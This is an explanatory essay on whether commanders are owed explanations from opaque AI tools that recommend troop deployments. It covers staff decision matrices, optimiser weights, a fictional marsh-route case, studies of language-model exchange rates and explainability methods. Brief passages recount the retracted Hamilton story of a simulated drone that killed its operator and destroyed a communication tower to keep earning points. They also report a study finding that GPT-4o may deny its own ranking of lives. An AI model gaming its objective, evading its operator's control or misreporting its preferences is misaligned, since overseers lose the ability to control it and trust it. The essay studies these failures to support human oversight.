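# Opaque AI Advice on Troop Deployment: Should Commanders Be Owed an Explanation?

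## How troop-deployment advice is produced, by staffs and by machines

Deploying troops means deciding which units go where, by which route, when and for what purpose. Officers call a complete set of these decisions a course of action. Traditionally, a staff of officers works out several by hand and recommends one to a commander, who decides. Armed forces now want software called decision support systems to do part of this work. These systems analyse information and recommend options to a person who keeps the authority to decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first ones to the 1970s and says they relied on decision trees written by hand. Newer ones learn from data, and a commander may receive their recommendation without the trade-offs behind it. A tool is opaque when its user cannot tell which considerations produced its output, whether because of complexity,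 secrecy or poor display.

Should a commander in that position be owed an explanation, meaning information about why the tool recommended one option over another? Suppose a tool recommends a route that will probably kill more soldiers than the alternative, because somebody gave weight to birds nesting along the other route. If the commander sees only a route and a score, he or she can't knowingly accept that trade or, as would be more likely, reject it. How new this problem is depends on how much human staffs already show their commanders, which is more than an outsider might expect.

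### How a staff arrives at a recommendation

The U.S. Army calls its method the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of extracts from doctrine, lists seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action, their analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and the production of orders. Field Manual 5-0 has been the Army's planning manual since 2022, and the Army's 2020 guide for staff officers, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, explains the middle steps in detail. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean paper, describes nearly the same sequence.

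In mission analysis, the staff works out what the mission requires, given the enemy, the ground, the available resources and the limits that higher headquarters has set. It then develops several courses of action. Each must be suitable (it does what the mission needs), feasible (the unit has the means), acceptable (the result is worth the likely losses and the resources used), distinguishable from the other options, and complete. The staff drops any option that fails one of these tests.

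The staff then wargames the surviving options around a map, playing each one in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win. For a brigade, one turn covers six to eight hours of the operation. After each turn the leader rules on what happened, usually with a calculator that estimates casualties from each side's combat power. The personnel section and the surgeon also estimate casualties. No such calculator exists for effects on the population, the terrain, morale and the environment, and the U.S. Army leaves these to the leader's judgement and experience alone. A program that is to count these effects needs numbers in place of that judgement.

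By the Army's planning figures, a moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to set up the game, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and half an hour for each further turn. Three turns therefore take at least two hours, and gaming three options takes most of a working day. A staff with only three hours in total cannot do this properly. Much of the appeal of automation is that it could save this time.

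The staff then compares the options. It recommends criteria, the commander approves them, and the staff scores every option against each one in a decision matrix, the document that matters most for the argument about explanations. The Army's example is a blank form with columns for each criterion's name, definition, raw data and score. The figures below are invented and follow one of the Army's scoring techniques, in which the best raw figure earns 100, the worst earns 0 and the rest fall proportionally in between.

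| Criterion | Definition | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Gallons burned on the move | 4,000 (score 100) | 4,100 (score 95) | 6,000 (score 0) |
| Casualties | Estimated killed and wounded | 12 (score 0) | 4 (score 80) | 2 (score 100) |
| Total, equal weights | | 100 | 175 | 100 |
| Total, casualties times 5 | | 100 | 495 | 500 |

A weight sets how much one consideration counts relative to the others. With equal weights, Option 2 ranks first by a wide margin. If the commander wants casualties to count five times as much as fuel, Option 3 narrowly beats it; the two options tie at a weight of 4.75. Anyone who can read the table can see that the choice between them depends only on whether sparing two casualties is worth 1,900 gallons of fuel.

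The scoring technique matters as much as the weights. A quicker technique ranks the options on each criterion, with 1 for the best, and adds up the ranks. On the figures above, all three options tie at 4, because the hundred gallons between Options 1 and 2 count for as much as the eight casualties between them. The U.S. Army warns its staffs that, with fuel and casualties as criteria, ranking can make one gallon equal to one casualty. The proportional technique can also mislead when there are only two options, because one must score 100 and the other 0 on every criterion, however small the difference.

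Schropfer (2016), a captain writing in the *Army Chemical Review*, called improper weighting of criteria a common mistake and gave examples. In one, the second of two options ranks first on three of four criteria, but a multiplier of six on the remaining criterion leaves the two options tied at 18 points each. The U.S. Army's own manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), also contained mistakes, and its April 2016 change sheet states that it "corrects errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". Readers could find and correct these errors because they were written down.

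The human process has flaws too. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the process, complains that staffs work up the one plan they expect the commander to want and add "two throwaways" for the sake of form. The matrix then justifies a choice that somebody has already made. Brender proposes a method of his own, which is not doctrine, in which risks to the mission always weigh more than risks to the force, and how much more is "completely at the planner's discretion". One planner may double the weight and another triple it, but the commander can at least see which weight the planner chose.

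After the staff makes its recommendation, the commander picks the option he or she thinks best, changes one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to work. If the staff is seriously divided, it should say so. The best option, in the Army's words, "reflects an acceptable relationship between the evaluation criteria", which leaves the commander to judge the trade-offs. The process thus already has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a recommendation before anybody acts on it. The matrix is also an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow without a separate explanation. The commander can ask the staff about anything the matrix leaves out, such as why the officer who estimated four casualties didn't expect seven.

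### Three kinds of software for the same job

A classical optimiser is the matrix's nearest relative. Programmers turn the map into a network of road segments and attach figures to each segment: hours of travel, gallons of fuel, expected casualties. They then write an objective function, the formula that the tool tries to make as large or as small as possible when it ranks options. A simple one might be:

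cost of a route = (a × expected casualties) + (b × hours) + (c × gallons of fuel)

Here a, b and c are the weights, and the quantities are totals over all the segments of the route. The program searches from the assembly area, repeatedly extending whichever partial route has the lowest cost so far, and stops once no unfinished route can still beat the best complete one. If no segment has a negative cost, the result is the lowest-cost route on that map under that formula. Whether it is a good route depends on the figures and the weights, which the search cannot check.

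With three weights, such a tool is as interpretable as the matrix. Park and colleagues also consider rule-based systems, the other old family of planning software, interpretable. An optimiser becomes opaque as it grows. A plan for a division involves hundreds of units and vehicles, timetables, and constraints on who may cross which bridge when, and a person who can read every line of the formula may still be unable to say which line decided the result. A vendor may also keep the default weights as a trade secret. But the most common cause of opacity could well be a screen that shows only the winning route and its score. The Army expects a staff officer with a whiteboard to remind the commander of the definitions and the raw figures. The program already has this information, so displaying it requires a design change rather than new science.

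In reinforcement learning, by contrast, engineers build a simulated battlefield and define a reward, a score that rises when the simulated force takes its objective and falls when it loses soldiers or time. The model, typically a neural network with very many adjustable values, starts by trying moves more or less at random. After each batch of simulated battles, the training program adjusts the values to make moves that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for turning any situation into a move.

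People write the reward, so its weights can be read, but the policy is whatever behaviour earned reward in the training simulator. It might steer units away from marshland because marshes are dangerous, or because the simulator exaggerates how slowly vehicles cross them, and no line in the network records which. Publishing the reward does not remove this opacity, which comes from learned behaviour. Park and colleagues report that critics often fault end-to-end learning models (systems that go from raw data to output with no hand-built steps) for limited interpretability, and they regard this as a serious concern where officers must justify decisions by doctrine. Security can also limit what users are shown, since the simulator may contain classified estimates of enemy strength that not every user has clearance to see.

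The simulator's doubtful quality makes the problem worse. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. It adds that learned models tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in, as models of shopping and traffic did when the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. The staff's casualty calculator presumably lacks adequate validation too. But the officer who uses it is instructed to correct it by judgement, and a commander can hardly correct a learned policy without knowing what it responds to.

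Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, can also draft a course of action in ordinary prose. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, relaying a report by Wired, describes demonstrations by the defence contractor Palantir. An analyst receives an alert about unusual enemy activity and asks a chatbot what unit might be responsible, and it suggests an armoured battalion. When the analyst asks for courses of action, the chatbot offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a tactical ground team, and the analyst can send these to a commander for approval. The software then generates routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam the enemy's communications.

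On its own, a language model of this kind does not use an explicit formula to rank options. Nobody has set a figure for weighing casualties against hours, and any tendency towards caution or boldness is spread across billions of numerical values that the model acquired in training, on data that the vendor may not disclose. Yet its output looks the least opaque of all, because it is written in sentences and can include reasons. Those reasons are a faithful explanation only if they describe what produced the option, and fluency is no evidence that they do. Probasco and colleagues have a related worry about products presented as an all-purpose "battle buddy", which is that a conversational interface encourages officers to treat the software as a companion and use it for tasks that nobody has tested.

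Real products combine the three. A language model may draft the options, a simulator estimate the losses and an optimiser pick the roads. The final comparison can look as tidy as a staff's matrix even though its casualty figure comes from a model whose workings nobody can interpret. To understand the comparison, a commander would have to ask where each number came from as well as how the criteria were weighted.

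### What is in use and on trial

Most of the public debate about military AI has been about targets. The ethical and legal questions are whether a person or object may lawfully be attacked and whether software has identified it correctly. Advice on deployment puts the commander's own soldiers at risk first, and its typical failure is a bad trade-off, which rechecking a satellite image will not reveal. Wood and colleagues distinguish software that recommends targets from other decision support, and both from autonomous weapons. They argue that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. The distinction is sound, but some software combines targeting and deployment advice. In the Palantir demonstration, the airstrike and the ground team appear on the same list.

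Palantir built the Maven Smart System for the U.S. military. According to the Washington Post, as quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, Maven together with Anthropic's language model Claude has become a tool "in daily use across most parts of the military". But nearly all accounts of its use in the 2026 war with Iran concern finding and ranking targets and recommending weapons. The public evidence on troop routes and courses of action comes from demonstrations, which show what the software can display but not what any headquarters does with it. The language model in Maven may also change, because the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk. NDTV reports that the company has filed two lawsuits in response.

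Thunderforge is closer to actual deployment planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, gave Scale AI a prototype contract, with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users were to be European Command and Indo-Pacific Command, which has since reverted to its old name, Pacific Command. Thunderforge's official purposes include "theater-wide resource allocation" (Defense One, 2025), which The Maritime Executive (2025) took to mean helping to decide how to deploy warships, aircraft and troops. Pacific Command planned to use the tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

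It is hard to say how far the project has come since then. In January 2026 two writers for Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026), still used the future tense in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, where they wrote that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. By October a news summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), described the technology as deployed at both commands. It cited independent tests in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. The summary does not name the testing organisation, and the same figure heads Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored promotion for an e-book, so it remains a vendor's figure until the testers publish. The promotion also applies the 36% to "planning time", but the test described in *Media Monitor*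 covered only mission analysis, which is one of seven planning steps and does not include the choice between options.

In a smaller trial in November 2025, U.S. Space Command brought together more than 70 leaders for four days to work on its 2026 campaign order. Four teams used three AI tools between them, switching tools on the second day to compare results, and staff members checked the output. An analyst at the command called the procedure "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports another trial, in which the Air Force used an AI system to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025.

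Outside the United States, the public record mostly describes plans. Probasco and colleagues list a NATO research team on reinforcement learning for decision support, a call by China's army for decision-making models at battalion and company level, and Anticipe, a French product from Thales that combines a wargaming tool with machine learning. Park and his co-authors, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, propose an architecture for a system that generates courses of action automatically. They do not report on one in service, and they say that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature other countries' systems are.

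Commanders may have clearances that academics lack, and so may be told things about a system that the public is not. But Probasco and colleagues expect that officers too will often not understand how a system works, or will not have kept up with its latest version. The commander's role may also soon shrink. Tadross and Jonker describe a move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene but does not have to approve each step.

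## Setting what the tool values: soldiers traded for wildlife, worked through

A small fictional case shows how much can depend on the weights in a planning tool. A battalion must reach a town by one of three routes. Route A is quick and fairly safe, but it crosses a marsh where a rare bird breeds, and the vehicles would destroy the nests. Route B skirts the marsh on a road within range of enemy artillery. Route C cuts across one corner of the marsh and joins the same road further on. The tool is a classical optimiser that looks for the lowest score on this formula:

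score = (100 × expected soldiers killed) + (1 × breeding pairs lost) + (10 × hours)

Expected deaths are an average over the ways the march might go, so a figure of 2 does not mean exactly two soldiers will die.

| Route | Expected soldiers killed | Breeding pairs lost | Hours | Score, counting pairs | Score, counting birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 400 | 6 | 660 | 1,060 |
| B | 6 | 20 | 7 | 690 | 710 |
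| C | 4 | 215 | 7 | 685 | 900 |

The tool recommends Route A when the formula works as its designers intended. Then the agency that supplies the wildlife data changes its feed to report individual birds, and nobody tells the people who maintain the tool. The software multiplies the new figure by the old weight, so every pair counts twice. Route B now has the lowest score by a wide margin, although it carries four more expected deaths than Route A, and the commander's screen shows only "Route B".

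The weights have not changed, so an inspector who read the formula would still find 100 for a soldier and 1 for wildlife, and would probably approve it. But the new feed changed the implied exchange rate, which is how much of one good the tool will give up for a unit of another, from the 100 breeding pairs per soldier that the designers set to 50. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an environmental exchange rate in much the same way, as the amount of material payoff that one environmental unit is worth to the agent. It adds that scaling all the weights by a common factor leaves the rates unchanged. Weights of 700, 7 and 70 would therefore produce the same routes as 100, 1 and 10. A commander who learns only that soldiers have a weight of 100 can't tell how the tool trades them against anything else.

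The two routes' scores were close even before the error. If w is the weight on a breeding pair, Route A scores 260 + 400w and Route B scores 670 + 20w. The scores are equal when 380w = 410, at a weight of about 1.08. An 8% increase would have been enough to send the battalion down the shelled road, and the mix-up over units doubled the weight. A slightly lower casualty estimate could also have changed the result. If the tool had estimated 5.6 deaths on Route B instead of 6, B would have scored 650 and beaten A's 660, even with correct bird data. The designer who set the weight at 1 rather than 1.1 probably did not know that four lives depended on the difference. A commander who saw only the scores of 660 and 690 could not have guessed that one route would kill three times as many soldiers as the other.

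The tool will never rank Route C first, whatever positive weights the designers choose, even though a commander might well prefer it. Route C is a compromise, with a death toll midway between the other two and a little over half of Route A's damage to the birds, and neither A nor B beats it on every count. For C to beat B, the two soldiers it saves must outweigh the 195 extra pairs it loses. For C to beat A, the 185 pairs it saves must outweigh two soldiers and an hour. Two soldiers would therefore have to be worth more than 195 pairs and less than 185, which is impossible.

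No adjustment of the weights will select C, because it is slightly worse than a route exactly halfway between A and B, which would mean 4 deaths, 210 pairs lost and 6.5 hours. A weighted sum selects only options on the outer edge of what is available, so it never picks a compromise that lies even slightly inside that edge. A staff using a decision matrix would at least have shown the commander C as an option, whereas an optimiser that displays only the top-scoring route hides it.

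### How a bad rate gets into a tool

Presumably nobody sets out to trade four soldiers for 380 pairs of birds. One likely origin is a legitimate rule that somebody has to turn into a number. Suppose a legal adviser writes that units should avoid serious harm to protected species, and the programmer makes this a hard limit of, say, 250 pairs lost. The limit rules out Route A, and C then beats B with the lower score, 685 to 690. So a tool can reach the compromise after all, though with two more expected deaths than on Route A. However, the limit doesn't protect against the error in the feed. If the data count individual birds instead of pairs, C appears to lose 430, which breaks the limit and leaves B as the only choice.

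Alternatively, the programmer could write the rule as a penalty so large that no plan would gain by breaking it. At 10 points a pair, Route B scores 870, against 2,620 for C and 4,260 for A. This is cautious about the birds, but it also makes ten pairs equal to one soldier, a ratio the adviser never wrote and the programmer may never have worked out.

Liptak's short story *Deficiency Agent*, published in January 2026, describes a mistake of this kind. A navigation system called TION sends a Marine resupply convoy on a long and unfamiliar route. Parker, the specialist whose job is to catch its oddities, asks why and learns only that it has found no threats there. The convoy drives into an ambush, and a bullet goes through one Marine's leg. TION then directs the trucks back towards the original route, and Parker concludes that it has written the man off. A medical flight arrives only after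 the lieutenant refuses to drive on. The detour turns out to lead past a classified sensor tower with a jammed wiper. TION had chosen it only because the tower had top priority, and it clears the convoy to carry on as soon as Parker cleans the lens.

Rondeaux, in *The Algorithmic Fog of War*, a response published alongside the story, blames a tool that treats combat and maintenance as equivalent variables in a function that humans cannot question. The second objection is stronger, because any formula that ranks routes has to put unlike things on one scale. Rondeaux allows that the sensor might have protected dozens of other convoys, so cleaning it could have been worth the danger. Whoever gave the tower top priority had probably never considered how many Marines' lives a clean sensor was worth. Parker and his lieutenant could not judge either, because they could not see the rate at which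 the tool traded danger against maintenance and lacked the clearance to know what the tower was for.

A better-known story involves a scoring formula that left something out. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator withheld permission to strike. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He still called it a "plausible outcome" in the society's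 later correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*.

The story has no value as evidence, since the events in it never happened. Its reasoning about objective functions is sound enough, because a formula with no term for the operator's life gives no reason to spare it. But the failure in the marsh example seems more likely and harder to notice. That formula does have a term for soldiers, with a weight that looks generous, and the tool follows its instructions exactly.

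A tool that learns from examples can favour wildlife even if it has no wildlife term. Suppose that engineers train a route planner on ten years of logged vehicle movements, mostly from exercises at home, where range rules keep vehicles out of nesting grounds. The planner learns to avoid marshes because marshland is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for nesting grounds. The detours used only a little extra fuel during the exercises, when nobody was shelling the road, but in a war they may get soldiers killed.

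An enemy can also exploit proxies. In Liptak's story, the dirty lens causes the detour, but a decoy exposes the convoy to attack. A child pulls a wagon of old mobile phones along a nearly empty street, and TION mistakes the signals for a crowd and diverts the trucks into side streets where gunmen are waiting. Rondeaux observes that an enemy can do this without hacking if it knows which patterns trigger a response. By the same reasoning, an enemy who noticed that a force's vehicles never enter nesting grounds would know which road to shell.

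### What language models give up for what

Language models bring in exchange rates that nobody wrote down. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out to measure them. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated most questions ten times and put them in both orders, because some models always pick the same letter when they are indifferent. To each outcome they then fitted a utility in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that:

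probability of preferring x to y = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a gap in utility into a probability, which is one half when the means are equal and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. For exchange rates, the outcomes were quantities of some good, such as lives saved in a given country, and in most cases the fitted utilities lay close to a logarithmic curve:

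U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Two quantities of different goods exchange for each other when their utilities are equal. The shape of the curve would matter in the marsh. In the optimiser's formula the four-hundredth pair counts as much as the first. On a logarithmic curve every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 200 pairs to 400 adds no more than going from one pair to two, and there is no single price for a bird. (A tool that added up utilities of this shape would even be immune to the confusion of birds with pairs, since doubling every count adds the same constant to each route.)

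The larger models chose consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. Mazeika and colleagues write that it may deny ranking one country's people above another's if asked directly, so an officer could not count on learning the rate by asking. Their method can also value animal species, and they mention the goat as a possible unit of value, but the rates they discuss are for people and AI systems.

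Mazeika and colleagues found the utilities stable across seven languages, misspelled questions, different labels for the options and long stretches of irrelevant code. A critic who reran the published code found that the size of the rates was much less stable than their order. The original question could be read as asking which of two pieces of news the model would rather hear, so the critic's version stated that whoever was not saved would die. With that wording, GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist's to 1.4. The paper's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, but agreed that the models have no single utility function and said that letting them reason before answering brings the rates much closer to one. The smaller figures are probably the better guide, because a planning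 tool would normally state the consequences of each route, but few armies would accept even a rate of 1.7 between two of their own soldiers.

It is also unclear how far these preferences extend beyond the questions that reveal them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models over religions, countries, policies and animal species. The fits predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay or translation won. Other language models, acting as blind judges, preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. So the models do not seem to work harder for outcomes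 that they rank highly. This should only partly reassure planners, because a staff that asks a model to rank three routes is asking it to choose between outcomes, and the preferences do affect such choices.

The closest test to the marsh case is a farm game. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors to bring in corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank that held more than enough. One briefing told the models that their score depended partly on their morality, without defining it. Under that briefing, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. When the researchers removed the moral criterion, all six reasoning models they could compare drove over at least 84%. DeepSeek V3.1 ran over a pig after noting that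 "the briefing doesn't mention any penalty".

Smaller changes also mattered. Adding four bullet points on how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. Turning off step-by-step reasoning, as a vendor might for speed, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 4.5% to 94.3%. Increasing the fuel needed to swerve from 1 unit to 8 had a more modest effect, raising the share of animals Sonnet 5 drove over from 17% to 38.7%. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property.

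On this evidence, a language model is unlikely by default to sacrifice soldiers for nesting birds. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) supports this. On its score for putting humans ahead of dogs, four of seven models gave 14.97 every time, while the adults in an earlier survey averaged 9.89. Operating instructions are a more realistic worry, because one paragraph of them can shift the rate tenfold and a military planning tool will contain many. A sentence about protected species, added by a contractor to satisfy a lawyer, might shift it just as far in the other direction. The size of that effect is unknown, because HarvestBench tested trade-offs between animals and fuel, not soldiers.

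Changing the supplier can also change the rate. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested what payment six models would accept on a user's behalf for various discomforts, and defined a model's price as the sum it accepted half the time. For pain at half the level the user could tolerate, four of the models began to accept at between 1 and 5 euros. GPT-4o did not accept until almost 150 euros, and Mixtral never did. If its dispute with Anthropic forces the Pentagon to replace the language model in Maven, the replacement may put a different price on pain or danger without anyone having decided what that price should be.

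Rates inferred from choices need care, because a model that picks Route B may put a high value on birds or may just overestimate the danger of mines on Route A. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then fit the cost function that best explains its decisions. Without the probabilities, an army could mistake a factual error for a moral one and correct the wrong thing.

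### What the law asks for the birds, and what anyone may ask of soldiers

The law of war gives some reason to include wildlife in the formula. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids methods of warfare that are intended or likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment, and requires care to protect against such damage. The damage must meet all three conditions, and some delegates at the negotiations took "long-term" to mean decades. The loss of 400 nests in one marsh would probably not meet this standard, even for a rare bird. The United States signed the protocol but has never ratified it, and does not accept that these provisions bind states outside the treaty.

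The International Committee of the Red Cross sets out duties below that threshold in its 2020 guidelines on protecting the natural environment in armed conflict. It regards the environment as civilian in character, so an attack must not cause environmental damage that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. In law, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary. A march is not one, so this test would not directly govern a choice of route. But the guidelines also call for due regard to the environment in military operations and for constant care to spare it, and a planner who gave the marsh no thought would have trouble showing either. The guidelines are the Red Cross's reading of the law and are not binding by themselves. Neither the guidelines nor the protocol specifies how many nests equal a soldier's life or requires a soldier to die to save a nest. They leave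 the weighing to the people who plan and decide on operations.

The debate over how much risk soldiers must accept to spare others is old, but it concerns people rather than wildlife. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, to whom the state owes more than it owes foreign civilians outside its effective control. They concluded that an army fighting terrorists among such civilians may put its own soldiers' safety first. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009 that this view erodes the distinction between combatants and non-combatants, on which the limits of war depend. They imagined that Hezbollah had seized an Israeli kibbutz, and argued that the army should take as much care if the civilians there were Lebanese villagers as if they were Israelis. In their view, soldiers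 must accept the same risks for the enemy's civilians as for their own.

Neither position would support the tool's recommendation. Kasher and Yadlin rank foreign civilians below soldiers, so they could hardly rank birds above soldiers. Margalit and Walzer ask soldiers to accept danger because their fighting puts innocent people at risk. That reason doesn't extend to birds, although it would apply if a village lived off the marsh. General Eisenhower addressed a closer case in Italy in December 1943, when he told his commanders that if they had to choose between a famous building and their own soldiers, "our men's lives count infinitely more and the buildings must go".

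If soldiers' lives have infinite weight, the tool will recommend Route A. It would still recommend Route A if the entire species bred in the marsh and the other road added only one expected death in a thousand marches, and in that case many people would hesitate. Eisenhower went on to say that the choice was not always so clear-cut.

A finite weight for the birds is therefore defensible, though reasonable people will disagree about its size. How the battalion got its rate is much harder to defend. Accountable officers and ministers might decide that soldiers should run some small risk to protect a species, but nobody made that decision for the marsh. A programmer typed 100 and 1, a change in somebody else's data feed halved the number of pairs that a soldier was worth, and the commander, who alone had the authority to accept or refuse the trade, saw only "Route B". Rondeaux doubts that better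 engineering can solve problems like this one, and she may be right when the rate is hidden in a neural network. Here, a column on the same screen showing expected deaths of 2, 6 and 4 would have been enough to make the commander ask why.

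## Getting reasons from the tool and checking that they are true

A commander who sees six expected deaths on Route B and two on Route A will want to know why the tool prefers B. Software can supply a reason in several ways, which differ in how much they would reveal about the fault in the marsh example, where the wildlife feed had switched from counting breeding pairs to counting birds. With a weighted formula, the simplest ways are to list the consequences of each route and to break down the difference in score:

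| | Route A | Route B | Route C | B minus A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected soldiers killed | 2 | 6 | 4 | +400 |
| "Breeding pairs" lost, as displayed | 800 | 40 | 430 | −760 |
| Hours | 6 | 7 | 7 | +10 |
| Score | 1,060 | 710 | 900 | −350 |

The raw figures are probably the most useful thing the screen could show, although they don't explain how the tool works. The last column gives the breakdown, in which each entry is the difference between the two routes' raw figures multiplied by the weight. A negative entry favours B because the lowest score wins. This breakdown is a faithful explanation in the strict sense, since the program's ranking follows from exactly this arithmetic. It shows that B won only because of the birds, and that A would have won by 410 points without them.

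The breakdown does not show why the birds counted for so much. A commander might reasonably blame the weight and tell the programmers to cut it from 1 to 0.5. That would give A a score of 660 and B a score of 690, the same as before the error, and the staff might think they had fixed the problem. But if the agency later went back to counting pairs, the tool would value the birds at half what its designers intended.

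Only a check of the inputs reveals the real fault. An officer with a survey of the marsh would know that it does not hold 800 breeding pairs. Even without a survey, a display that put yesterday's figures beside today's would show the wildlife losses on all three routes doubling overnight, which is faster than any bird population can grow. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that would support a similar check. Software that recommends routes for troop movements would have to set out the advantages and risks of each route and attach a justification that an officer can trace to the data sources. One measure of the system would be the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence. The design has no prototype. In the marsh case, a complete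 chain would have led an officer to the right agency and file, but it would not have been enough to reveal the fault unless it recorded units as well as sources.

Finding the error also helps little if nobody can correct the figure before the battalion leaves. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) pairs explainability with "tellability", meaning a person's ability to give the machine facts it lacks.

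### "Why not A?"

In 2017, Gunning managed a programme on explainable AI at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists the questions that users need answered, including "Why not something else?" Commanders would naturally ask this, because they often have an alternative in mind. Researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation, because it compares the chosen option with one that the user names.

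In the marsh case, the tool's explanation could be that Route A does 760 points worse on wildlife, while its advantages in lives and time are worth only 410. It could also be that Route A would have come first if it had destroyed fewer than 450 "pairs", or that Route B would still have outscored A with nine expected deaths instead of six. All three are correct on the tool's figures. A busy officer could accept the statement about 450 pairs as a fact about the marsh, but the one about nine deaths would make almost anyone stop and think. Programs that generate such explanations commonly look for the smallest change that would alter the result. But to decide whether 350 fewer birds is a smaller change than three or four more deaths, a programmer has to put birds and deaths on one scale, which is what caused the original problem.

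A sensitivity test varies one weight at a time to find the point at which the recommendation flips. With the correct data, it flips when the wildlife weight rises by only 8%, from 1 to about 1.08. With the doubled counts and a wildlife weight of w, Route A scores 260 + 800w and Route B scores 670 + 40w. These are equal when 760w = 410, at a weight of about 0.54, so the weight would have to fall by 46% to change the recommendation. An officer who read this result in the usual way would conclude that Route B was a safe choice, even though the correct data show that the decision is close.

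The test works better if it also varies the data. Halving the wildlife figures puts A back on top, which shows the staff how much depends on one feed and gives them a reason to check it. Keeping old results would also help. If the flipping point has fallen from 1.08 to 0.54 and nobody has changed the formula, something has probably happened to the data.

### From simulated soldiers to neural networks

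These methods work because the marsh tool has a formula with named parts. Software was generally easier to explain when people wrote its rules, as they did for Full Spectrum Command, a U.S. Army training game in which the player commands about 120 simulated infantry soldiers. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) introduced the term "explainable AI" for a feature of this game. The program split each order into smaller tasks and logged them. An order to clear a building, for example, became securing the perimeter and then assaulting. In the review after the game, the player could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, strength and ammunition. The program answered by filling in a prepared sentence from its log.

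The answers were faithful, because the log recorded what the program had done, but they were shallow. A player could learn that the platoon would secure the perimeter before the assault, but not why it should. The rule contained the order of the tasks, and only the people who wrote it knew the reason for that order. A score breakdown has the same limit. It can show that a soldier's life has a weight of 100, but not who chose that number or why.

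The developers had originally also included explanations for squads and fire teams. They removed these partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. This may be forgivable in a training game, but in a tool that plans real marches, an explanation that reveals a departure from doctrine serves its purpose, and a vendor would have the same motive to remove it. No one found out whether the explanations helped. The Army's 2003 evaluation of the game reported that 60% of soldiers thought it had high training value, but its results did not mention the explanation feature.

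Van Lent and colleagues describe an older system, Debrief (1994), which restored a simulated pilot's recorded state at the moment of a decision, changed the facts and observed which changes altered the decision. Many later methods for neural networks use the same approach, because a trained network has no list of tasks to log.

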